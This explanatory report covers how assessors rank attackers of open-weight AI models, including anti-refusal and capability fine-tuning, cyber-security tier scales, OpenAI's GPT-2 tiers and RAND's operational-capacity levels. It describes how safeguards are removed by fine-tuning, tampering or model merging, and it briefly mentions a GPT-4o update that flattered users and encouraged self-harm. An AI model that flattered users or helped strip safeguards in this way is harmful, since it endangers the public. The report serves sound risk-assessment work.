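# Attacker tiers in risk assessments of open-weight AI models

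## What attacker tiers are for

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Some people who download such a model may want to do harm with it. Assessors (the developers who release models and the outside institutes that test them) worry most about biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Attackers vary widely in what they can do. A student with a rented graphics chip can alter a model a little, while a government laboratory can retrain it for months. Assessors therefore sort the attackers they imagine into attacker tiers, which group people or organizations with similar skill and resources. Other writers call an attacker an "adversary" or a "threat actor".

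### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model is a large network of simple computing units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two of them. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a training algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it gets the benefit of that spending without paying for it.

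Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on a much smaller set of new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. This costs far less than the original training because the model already has its general knowledge. Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again to undo that training.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI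 cannot recall the downloaded copies, and it cannot monitor them because people run them on their own machines. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A developer may ship a content filter with the weights, but any user can switch it off.

Withdrawing a released model still has some value. The UK AI Security Institute notes in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and Bengio and colleagues think that removal from hosting sites is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Motivated malicious users find a copy elsewhere, so the value of this safeguard also depends on who is trying to get around it.

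### Removing refusals and adding skills

Malicious fine-tuning is further training that removes a model's refusals or raises its ability to cause harm. Assessors also do it before release to see what an attacker would get. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the paper on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, divides malicious fine-tuning into two kinds, and much of the later argument about tiers depends on the difference between them.

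Anti-refusal training stops a model from declining harmful requests. It adds no new knowledge, so whatever the model can explain about a pathogen was already in the weights. The attacker needs examples of a model complying with such requests, a modest amount of computing power and some familiarity with standard tools. Often the attacker can skip the training, because others have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

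Capability training makes a model better at tasks in a dangerous domain, and it requires more from the attacker at nearly every step. The attacker has to collect material the model has not yet mastered and know the field well enough to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a score rewards its successes, also requires building the tasks and the scoring. The training runs are longer, cost more in computing, and take experience to manage. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But the skills are dual-use, so a group that trains a model on ordinary science or defensive security work may make it more dangerous without meaning to. An attacker who starts from that model may be able to skip some of the hard work.

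Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or internal workings that defeats its safeguards. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form. Others include deleting selected parts of the network, merging two models, and steering the internal signals while the model runs. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious. If that is right, the useful question is which attackers could remove a model's safeguards and what resources they would need.

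### Tiers, boundaries and profiles

An assessor needs a way of describing attackers. The simplest is to rank them in tiers, perhaps from a lone hobbyist to a state programme. A tier boundary is the skill, money, time or other resource that separates one tier from the next. Assessors can check a boundary such as "less than $10,000", but "well-resourced" hardly works as one because two assessors can use the term for budgets that differ a hundredfold.

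A ladder also assumes that skill, money and time rise together, but a rich group may have no biologist. An attacker profile avoids this assumption by rating one attacker separately on each attribute, such as money and expertise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues for such profiles. Most of what follows about the purpose of tiers also applies to profiles.

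Most immediately, assessors use attacker tiers to decide how hard to try to make the model dangerous. Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, has no natural stopping point, because assessors can always write another prompt, attach another tool or train the model for another week. The imagined attacker provides one. Zhang proposes that assessors test against the least skilled attackers with prompts that try to talk the model out of its refusals, and against experts with fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and added software. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice on AI accept a similar duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their elicitation must match the capabilities of potential misuse actors, and the code gives fine-tuning as one example of how to do this.

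An attacker's budget matters as much as their technique. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that readers should interpret a risk estimate in light of the computing budget behind it, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An assessor who spends a few hundred dollars has tested the model against an attacker with a similar budget, regardless of the tier named in the report.

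Readers also need the tier to know which attackers a result applies to. Zhang argues that results which leave the attacker unnamed "cannot be reliably interpreted". For example, Zhang notes that assessors often let a model attempt a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Whether they should allow five attempts or a hundred depends on how much time and money the attacker can spend, which a policy that refers only to "realistic" attackers doesn't specify. Claims about defences need a named attacker for the same reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what a safeguard must achieve, which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming.

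Finally, the tier bears on the decision to release. A developer can't tighten access to open weights later, as it can with a closed model, so it has to judge the attackers correctly before release. If any hobbyist could make the model dangerous, a great many people could misuse it. If only a state programme could, far fewer attackers matter, and some of them could do the same harm without the model. A developer might reasonably publish in the second case and refuse in the first, but only after testing at both levels. The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release, and OpenAI named its own tests among the reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

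### One model, two verdicts

The result of a risk assessment depends heavily on which attacker it assumes. Suppose a developer will not publish a model's weights if any modified version it tests can answer more than 60 out of 100 questions about handling a dangerous pathogen. Before any modification, the model refuses almost every question and scores 3.

The developer first imagines a hobbyist with $500 and two free weeks. At $2.50 an hour, the money rents a chip for 200 hours. Employees acting as the hobbyist spend 20 of those hours on anti-refusal training with a dataset from the internet, and the rest on prompts and repeated attempts. The model stops refusing and its score rises to 41, but it passes the assessment.

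Next the developer imagines a team of six, two of them biologists, with $2 million and three months. Employees acting as this team write thousands of new training questions and train the model to search the scientific literature. The retrained model scores 68 and fails.

Both tests used the same weights, questions and limit. If the developer announces that its model "stayed below the limit under fine-tuning", that is true for the hobbyist but not for the team, and someone who reads only the announcement can't tell which attacker it describes. A claim that a model is safe under fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies who did the fine-tuning.

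Two tests, at $500 and $2 million, also don't show where between those budgets the danger begins. Suppose a third test, with one competent engineer and $40,000, produces a score of 61. The model then fails against anyone with the budget of a small business, which the first two tests could not have shown. Where the boundaries between tiers are set can matter as much as the number of tiers.

### Uplift and marginal risk

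A test score does not directly show how much harm a model could cause, so assessors use two comparisons to help estimate it. One is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving one group of people access to a model, withholding it from a similar group, and comparing the results. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave one group of novices access to several leading language models and let a second group use only internet search. The first group was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks. That is a large effect, but the ratio alone does not show how capable the novices became, because a rise from 5 to 20 per cent and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold. The trial also measured uplift only for novices. An expert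 who already knows the answers gains little from a model that supplies them, but may gain a good deal from one that plans experiments or speeds up routine work. A model's uplift therefore depends on the person and the task.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model may give novices great uplift over a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model is already free to download. Developers of open-weight models rely on this comparison with what is already available, but it has two weaknesses. First, Zhang points out that assessors who start from different assumptions about the attacker use different baselines, so their figures for added risk are not comparable. Second, small increases accumulate. Five releases that each raise the best freely available score by three points raise it by fifteen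 in total, though each developer can say that it added little. Bengio and colleagues warn of this accumulation, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to weigh absolute risk as well for the same reason.

### The person who modifies and the person who uses

The person who alters a model and the person who uses it to do harm can be different people, although the discussion so far has treated them as one attacker, whether a person or a team. The modifier needs chips, training data and knowledge of machine learning. The user needs a harmful aim and the means to pursue it, such as a laboratory or access to a network, but may know nothing about how models work. The two don't have to meet, because a modifier can post the altered weights online for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

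A single ranking of tiers tends to combine these roles. It places the hobbyist in the lowest tier for lack of money and training skill, and the assessor concludes that the hobbyist will have a model with most of its refusals intact, or at best a crudely altered one. In the invented example, the hobbyist's own efforts reached 41. If the funded team publishes its version, the hobbyist has a model that scores 68 without spending anything on training. The hobbyist may still lack the skill to act on the answers, a limit on the user that an uplift trial can measure. The cost of fine-tuning limits the modifier, so it protects against low-tier users only until a more capable modifier shares the result.

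## Cyber-security scales and the GPT-2 tiers, to 2023

Computer security specialists were ranking attackers for years before AI developers did. They did so to work out how much defence a system needed, which depended on who was likely to attack it. Their scales describe outsiders trying to break into a system. AI assessors later adopted the levels, and sometimes the wording, to describe attackers who do not need to break in because they have downloaded the model.

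### Using flaws, finding them and creating them

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an intruder can use. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) sorts attackers into six tiers, mainly by what they can do with vulnerabilities. The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and its task force had spent 18 months studying whether American military systems would keep working under attack.

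Attackers in Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public. Tier I attackers run programs that other people wrote, often to brag about it, while Tier II attackers can write their own. Attackers in Tiers III and IV find flaws that nobody has reported. Those in Tiers V and VI create flaws in sound products, for instance by altering hardware before the customer receives it, which can take years and billions of dollars. The task force thought that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could do this.

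Its main example is a set of sixteen IBM typewriters with a doctored part that reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The part sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby Soviet listening post. The Americans found out only because another country's intelligence service tipped them off.

Within each of the upper two pairs, the tiers differ mainly in size. Tier IV attackers work in larger and better organized teams than Tier III attackers, and a Tier VI state has the people and money to run many operations at once, using spies and blackmail as well as software. Some boundaries on the scale are therefore matters of degree. An analyst can check whether a group has ever used a flaw that nobody had reported, but the definitions give no headcount for a "larger" team.

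The task force used the tiers to decide what to spend money on. It judged that well-run defences could stop Tiers I and II. The military also had to plan to limit the damage from break-ins by Tiers III and IV. No defence would reliably keep out Tiers V and VI, so the United States had to deter them.

The Defense Science Board also warned that attackers do not always operate at their own tier. Strong attackers use the simplest method that works and hide among the many weaker ones. States may lend advanced capabilities to groups that act for them. A tier describes what an attacker could build, but attackers can often use tools they could not have built themselves. Ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000. Small teams of the military's own testers, working for a few days with publicly available tools, disrupted exercises so badly that the organizers had to start again without the intrusion.

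### One score from five factors

The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, uses a points system instead of a ladder. Evaluators attack the product themselves, and for each attack that works they calculate the "attack potential", a measure of the effort required. They rate five factors: the time the attack takes, the attacker's expertise, the attacker's knowledge of the product's design, the access needed and the equipment needed. A published table assigns points to each rating, and the total falls into one of five bands: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) or Beyond High (25 and above).

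In an invented example, a hardware expert spends three weeks attacking an electronic door lock. The expert works from a design document that the maker shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, uses fifty locks, and measures their power consumption with specialised instruments. The expert then publishes a program that opens the lock from an ordinary laptop. The table gives the points for the expert and for a later attacker who downloads the program.

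| Factor | Expert who develops the attack | Points | Attacker who downloads the program | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 | Up to one day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Access | Moderate (under a month, under 100 samples) | 4 | Easy (under a day, under 10 samples) | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | Standard | 0 |
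| **Total** | **High** | **21** | **Basic** | **1** |

The lock hasn't changed, but its rating falls from High to Basic because one person did the work and shared it. People who publish "uncensored" versions of open-weight models save later users the same kind of effort.

The band also determines whether a product passes. If the maker claims that the lock resists attackers of High potential, a successful 21-point attack disproves the claim and the lock fails. If the maker claims resistance only up to Moderate, the lock passes, even though the same attack opens it.

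Adding the factors assumes that an attacker can trade one for another, such as expertise for time. If the other factors are zero, a layman who needs three months scores 10, and so does an expert who needs one month. Both attacks count as Enhanced-Basic, but a safeguard that takes expertise to defeat would stop only the layman. The total doesn't show which attacker the evaluators had in mind.

The points are also inexact. The standard describes the values as "not mathematically proven", and its own worked example can be scored in several ways. Users choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no digit repeated and no runs such as 3456. Four digits allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses, so a careful attacker makes 60 an hour and needs 2,513 on average, or about 42 hours. The example gives this attack a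 score of 1, for time. But it also describes access to the terminal as "easy", which adds 1 point under the table, for a total of 2. Easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal would count as moderate, which raises the total to 5. All three totals fall into the lowest band, so the difference does not affect the rating here. It could near a boundary, since the Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide.

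The Common Criteria text names motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points, noting that evaluators can rarely turn it into a probability of attack. Money has no row of its own either, and counts only indirectly, for instance when the equipment is very expensive.

This table, though not written for language models, can be applied to an attacker who has the weights. Access scores 0, because the attacker can make any number of private copies and work on them with no risk of detection. Knowledge of the design scores close to 0, because anyone who can run the model can inspect its structure. Only time, expertise and equipment still distinguish a weak attacker from a strong one.

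### Skill apart from resources

OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), the current text of a standard that security teams use to share information about attackers, has seven levels of "sophistication". At the lowest level, "none", people run tools they do not understand and cannot aim at a chosen target. "Minimal" attackers use well-known scripts against known weaknesses. "Intermediate" attackers have the skills of an IT professional and plan their own attacks, but use other people's toolkits. "Advanced" attackers write their own tools for flaws that are already public, and "expert" attackers also exploit unknown ones. "Innovators" invent new attack techniques. "Strategic" attackers are states that plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery.

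Much of this wording closely matches the Defense Science Board's definitions of Tiers I to V. The new levels are "none", at the bottom, and "intermediate", which separates people who only run a script from those who plan an attack around a toolkit. Tier VI, a state that combines hacking with all its other military and intelligence powers, has no counterpart.

The important change in OASIS is that it separates skill from resources. The standard notes that a brilliant attacker may have almost no money, while an organized crime ring may back an attacker with minimal skill. The Defense Science Board's single scale cannot represent either of them. But the separation is incomplete. Only a state can be classed as strategic, and the definition of an innovator typically includes being "well-funded" and working in a team, so a poor but inventive attacker working alone would have the skill of an innovator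 without matching the description.

The standard also has labels for roles, such as writing the malicious software, running the servers, paying for the attack and carrying it out. One attacker may fill several roles. An assessor of an open-weight model could use these labels to describe the person who retrains the model separately from the person who uses it. Zhang later adapted the seven levels of sophistication to AI skills as one part of a broader attacker profile.

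### Records of what attackers did

Two other well-known frameworks organize attacks by what the attacker did. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, takes remote control and finally pursues their goal, such as stealing files. A defender who interrupts any stage can stop the attack. MITRE ATT&CK is a knowledge base of tactics drawn from real incidents. Security teams use it to imitate known attackers and look for gaps in their own defences. A related catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, extends it to AI systems.

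These frameworks rest on firmer evidence than any scale of attacker tiers, because they describe behaviour that somebody observed. Zhang argues that this also makes them less useful before a model's release, when the assessor has to consider people who have not yet acted. The frameworks also do not show what resources an attacker had. An investigator may learn from a log that an intruder installed a program on a server, but learn little about how many people were involved or what they spent.

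The Kill Chain also depends on a defender watching the attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home does not use any network the developer controls, so the developer has no stage to interrupt. If that person later uses the model to break into a company, the company can still apply the Kill Chain to the break-in.

### Three tiers for GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI applied attacker tiers to the release of a language model. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the model in four sizes over nine months, from the smallest (124 million parameters) in February to the largest (1.5 billion) in November. The pauses gave staff time to look for misuse of one size before publishing the next. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*,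 Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described the attackers they considered and what they had learned about them.

OpenAI put people with little skill and few resources in the lowest tier. They might act from ideology or curiosity, and might try to bias a model by altering its training data. The example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Internet trolls had taught it to post offensive messages. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so OpenAI thought this kind of poisoning unlikely and expected low-skilled attackers to rely on malicious prompts.

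The middle tier covered people with moderate programming skills and resources who were able and willing to build a malicious product. They might connect GPT-2 to a program that filled forums with spam or generated fake news articles. Programmers had already built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. The tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups organized on the same sites. OpenAI still saw little immediate risk, because turning such tools into a working operation takes time.

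The highest tier consisted of "advanced persistent threats", a computer-security term for skilled, well-resourced groups with long-term aims, such as those sponsored by states. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and that governments and specialised companies were better placed to do so. OpenAI instead supported outside research on the problem.

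The Defense Science Board distinguishes its tiers largely by an identifiable act, such as finding an unreported flaw. The GPT-2 tiers have no equally clear test, and no budget, team size or length of time separates one from the next. They also do not specify who could fine-tune the model, even though the published weights allowed it. A graduate student who retrains GPT-2 on propaganda over a weekend, without building any product, could belong to the lowest or the middle tier.

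### The evidence behind the GPT-2 tiers

OpenAI's evidence about attackers came largely from monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate campaigns. Staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. They believed press coverage in February had prompted most of this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. A few announced plans to misuse the model. Some discussed spam and phishing, where an attacker sends huge numbers of messages and needs only a few replies, but staff saw nobody writing code or instructions for it. By November, staff had concluded that the lower tiers posed a less immediate threat than they had thought.

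This monitoring provides reasonable evidence about amateurs, who tend to talk in public, but very little about state-backed groups, which do not discuss their plans on open forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this gap and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The monitoring therefore covered the two lower tiers best and mostly missed the attackers OpenAI considered most likely to misuse the model.

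OpenAI also could not assume that low-skilled attackers would stay low-skilled. In 2019 it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. Solaiman and colleagues expected this difficulty to encourage someone to build an easy public service for mass-producing text. They compared it with LOIC, a simple program that let people with no technical skill help flood a website with traffic. Withholding the largest model would not have prevented such a service for long, because motivated people could reproduce the model. Students at Brown University had already published a similar one, partly to show that it was possible.

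Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism assembled four datasets of extremist material and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each to test whether each model's writing matched the ideology of its source. Because ideology is hard to score, they used two indirect measures. They listed the ten most distinctive terms in each model's output, and they used software to group the texts by topic and checked whether the groups matched the ideologies. They concluded that a fine-tuned model picked up the finer points of an ideology fairly quickly when it answered a specific prompt.

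The experiment showed that specialists in extremism, working outside an AI company, could train a general model to produce propaganda for a chosen cause. It did not show that the propaganda would persuade anyone, and distinctive vocabulary is a weak sign of a coherent ideology. The researchers also had institutional support and knew which texts to collect, so their success doesn't show how well a hobbyist would have done. In the terms used for later models, the training was closer to capability training than to anti-refusal training, since it taught the model to produce a particular kind of material.

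Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team tested GROVER, a model that other researchers had built to generate and recognize fake news, and found that it missed most of the fine-tuned models' output. But GROVER hardly ever mistook human writing for machine text, so even one or two flagged messages in a hundred from the same account would be grounds for suspicion. OpenAI's test showed a smaller effect. The original GPT-2 could recognize GPT-2's output with 83 to 85 per cent accuracy under one common way of generating text. Fine-tuning the generating model on Amazon reviews lowered this to 76 per cent, where guessing would give 50. An attacker able to fine-tune could therefore also get past some of the defences, which the three tiers did not take into account.

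### Cheaper and shared fine-tuning

By 2023 far more people could fine-tune a large model. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that this would help small non-state groups do harm and make powerful models harder to oversee.

They described several ways researchers had cut the cost of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it reduced the number of trained parameters about ten-thousandfold, to about 17.5 million, and appeared to work as well as training all of them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Together, the two techniques cut the memory needed for fine-tuning fifteenfold, so a job that had filled fifteen chips could fit on one.

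Other methods let people divide the cost. In decentralized training, owners of scattered computers train one model together over ordinary, slow connections. In one experiment, the network was a hundred times slower than a data centre's, but training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. People can also fine-tune separate copies of a model and combine them. If one group trains one copy in a language and a second group trains another to do a task, the combined model may do the task in that language, although neither group paid for both.

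In their argument about malicious use, Chan and colleagues asked readers to imagine all the small groups that would like to carry out a chemical attack. Each group weighs what it hopes to gain against the difficulty and the risk. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change what a group hopes to gain, but it makes an attack less difficult, because the group can train a model to coach it through the work. It may also help governments monitor and stop such groups. Chan and colleagues judged that attackers would gain more than defenders, so some groups for which an attack had been just out of reach would now attempt one.

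That judgement is the weakest step, because the paper supports it with reasoning but no measurements. The paper describes the balance between attack and defence as still very uncertain, and the models of 2023 as seemingly no help with chemical weapons, so the argument applied mainly to later models. The argument also depends on the group having suitable training data, which cheap computing does not supply. In 2023 researchers still disagreed about whether text written by other models was an adequate substitute.

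Chan and colleagues had a different concern about shared fine-tuning. They thought it likely that some people would build models this way for legitimate reasons, such as adapting one to their own purposes. But the results might be powerful enough to need testing for dangerous capabilities, which takes time, money and outside experts. It would be hard to make a loose and perhaps anonymous collective pay for the testing, and an outside body might not keep up with the number of models. A malicious group could wait and download what the collective had made without joining it.

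The paper's possible remedies include an early experiment by Henderson and colleagues, who tried to build a model that would be as hard to fine-tune for a chosen harmful task as a new model would be to train from scratch. If defences like that worked, they would raise the cost of retraining again. Without them, tier boundaries based on money go out of date as training gets cheaper. An assessor who decides that only a group with $50,000 could retrain a model will be wrong once the same job costs $5,000. Any scale that attaches a budget to each tier has this problem, including RAND's five levels of operational capacity. Boundaries based on expertise move more slowly, because attackers still need to know what to train on even when training is cheaper.

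## RAND's five levels of operational capacity, 2023 to 2026

RAND, a US non-profit research organization, built its scale of attackers to help AI companies keep their model weights secret. It published an interim report in 2023. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) then sorted attempts to steal a model into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Several companies had promised to protect their models in proportion to the danger, and RAND wanted to give them and policymakers a common way to describe which attackers a given defence would stop.

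Other writers have since applied the levels to people who misuse AI models, including models they don't have to steal. For open-weight models, the levels work only if the resources that make someone better at stealing a model also make them better at fine-tuning one.

### Five levels on one scale

RAND gives each level a size, a budget and a length of time, which the GPT-2 tiers lacked.

| Level | People | Expertise | Budget for the operation | Time | Existing infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
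|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** Amateur attempts | 1 | Some limited professional expertise in information security | Up to $1,000 | Several days | None | None |
| **OC2** Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal cyber infrastructure | None |
| **OC3** Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 (or an insider with far fewer resources) | Experienced information-security professionals (insiders have much less expertise) | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None for outsiders; significant for insiders |
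| **OC4** Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experience in several relevant professions, such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not stated separately |
| **OC5** Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | The same range of professions, years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State-level infrastructure built over decades, plus the same state resources | Access developed over decades |

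Nevo and colleagues knew that attackers vary separately in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and access, and they cite the STIX standard, which describes some of these traits. They still put attackers on a single scale because companies needed a simple order in which to strengthen their defences. By definition, each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it.

The levels' titles are only examples, and the definitions override them. A crime syndicate of two people with $5,000 and a few weeks belongs in OC2, even though the title of OC3 mentions syndicates. The levels classify operations, so one group can work at several levels. When a capable hacker group attacks targets at random, RAND counts that as OC2. A national intelligence agency's routine work is OC4, and the leading countries can carry out more than a hundred such operations a year. Only a handful of the agency's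 most important operations reach OC5.

The figures in each definition are upper limits. An operation belongs in OC2 if it is roughly comparable to, or weaker than, one capable person with $10,000 and several weeks. Anything clearly stronger goes into OC3, where the limit is $1 million. The budget limits rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100 from each level to the next, so OC3 and OC5 cover much wider ranges than OC2 and OC4.

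These ranges are so wide that an assessor could miss the budget at which a model becomes dangerous, such as the $40,000 in the invented example of the pathogen questions. An assessor who tested only at the top of OC2 and the top of OC3 might find that the model passed at $10,000 and failed at $1 million, and report that it was dangerous in the hands of a crime syndicate. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, so its method does not imply that attackers cluster at these sums.

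### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a building by force. They looked for proof that somebody had used each method against a real system. Where they found none, they kept the method if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said it had happened in secret.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff at AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. For each attack method they commented on, the experts estimated how likely one operation at each level was to succeed. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The experts saw draft scores, proposed changes and discussed them in workshops.

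| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw nobody has reported | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing someone to cooperate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Methods scoring above 1, out of 38** | **10** | **15** | **29** | **37** | **38** |

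RAND treats a method as feasible for a level when it scores above 1. The bottom row gives the number of feasible methods at each level. By far the largest increase is between OC2 and OC3, where 14 more methods become feasible. This increase supports a tier boundary for theft better than any evidence supports the GPT-2 tiers. A company protecting itself against OC3 has to deal with bribery, extortion and physical access to its systems, which it could largely ignore at OC2.

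However, part of that increase comes from how RAND built the level. Each score describes whichever attacker within the level is best at that method. OC3 includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, who may never work together, but its column describes a single attacker with an employee's physical access to machines and a criminal gang's ability to find unreported flaws.

The scores are also for attacks on an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The estimates reflect attackers' willingness as well as their ability. An army could presumably occupy an office, but few governments would accept the consequences, which may help explain why a military takeover scores only 2 even at OC5.

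Nevo and colleagues note that a low score for one operation can still mean a high overall risk. Suppose an amateur has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would score 1. If 20 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This matters even more for open weights, because many people can try and anyone who succeeds can share the result.

The scores are structured expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each published score as a rough "center of mass". RAND overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the expert's claim. It also marked seven methods, including password cracking and tricking staff, as likely to change very quickly.

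### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also largely agreed about ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws, but differed widely over spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. They were divided over side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from physical traces such as the signals a machine gives off. Most of them agreed that nobody could be confident about attacks aimed specifically at AI systems.

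Experts disagreed more sharply about defence. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations at the OC level with the same number. Some experts thought the measures RAND proposed for SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to OC5.

Secrecy probably explains much of this. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. OpenAI's evidence about GPT-2's attackers had the same gap, so the upper boundaries on both scales are less certain than the lower ones.

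The full cost of building a capability, which RAND calls the end-to-end cost, overstates what the next attack will cost a state that already owns the tools. If a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, a state that already has one may be able to use it in an attack for much less. Suppose an intelligence agency spends $5 million developing a tool and uses it in 50 operations. The average is $100,000 per operation, but the fifty-first may cost only a few thousand dollars in staff time.

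RAND's definitions allow for this by limiting the budget to "the specific operation" and listing existing infrastructure separately. The dollar figures alone don't show that distinction. An OC4 operation might spend $10 million, but it also relies on equipment and access that a newcomer with $10 million could not buy in a year. Similarly, a laboratory that already owns a cluster of chips can fine-tune a model for little more than the cost of electricity and staff time, while a hobbyist has to rent the chips.

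### What a release changes

Nevo and colleagues stated that they considered only the theft or copying of weights, and they noted that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. All 38 methods are ways to obtain weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has.

RAND also thought that stolen weights would be easy to misuse. A thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights might reveal. The thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. So in RAND's account, nearly all the resources in the table go into getting the weights rather than using them.

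That is a fair description of someone who runs a released model as it is. It also nearly fits someone who does anti-refusal training, since an OC1 budget would usually cover the computing. Capability training, however, takes money and effort after the attacker has the weights. Some of the resources in RAND's levels matter again at that stage, though often for other reasons.

The budget limits carry over best. At $2.50 an hour for a rented chip, the rate in the invented example, the OC1 limit of $1,000 buys 400 hours and the OC2 limit buys 4,000. The OC3 limit of $1 million buys 400,000 hours, enough to run about 180 chips continuously for three months. These figures assume that the attacker spends money only on chips, not on wages or data. An assessor can at least use them to decide how large a training run to attempt.

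Time still matters too, but RAND's time limits are harder to justify for fine-tuning an open-weight model than for stealing weights. A thief may be discovered, or the company may repair the flaw the thief was using, but a fine-tuner faces neither problem. Several days may be a reasonable guess at an amateur's patience, but an amateur who fails this week can try again next year, perhaps with better tools that someone else has published.

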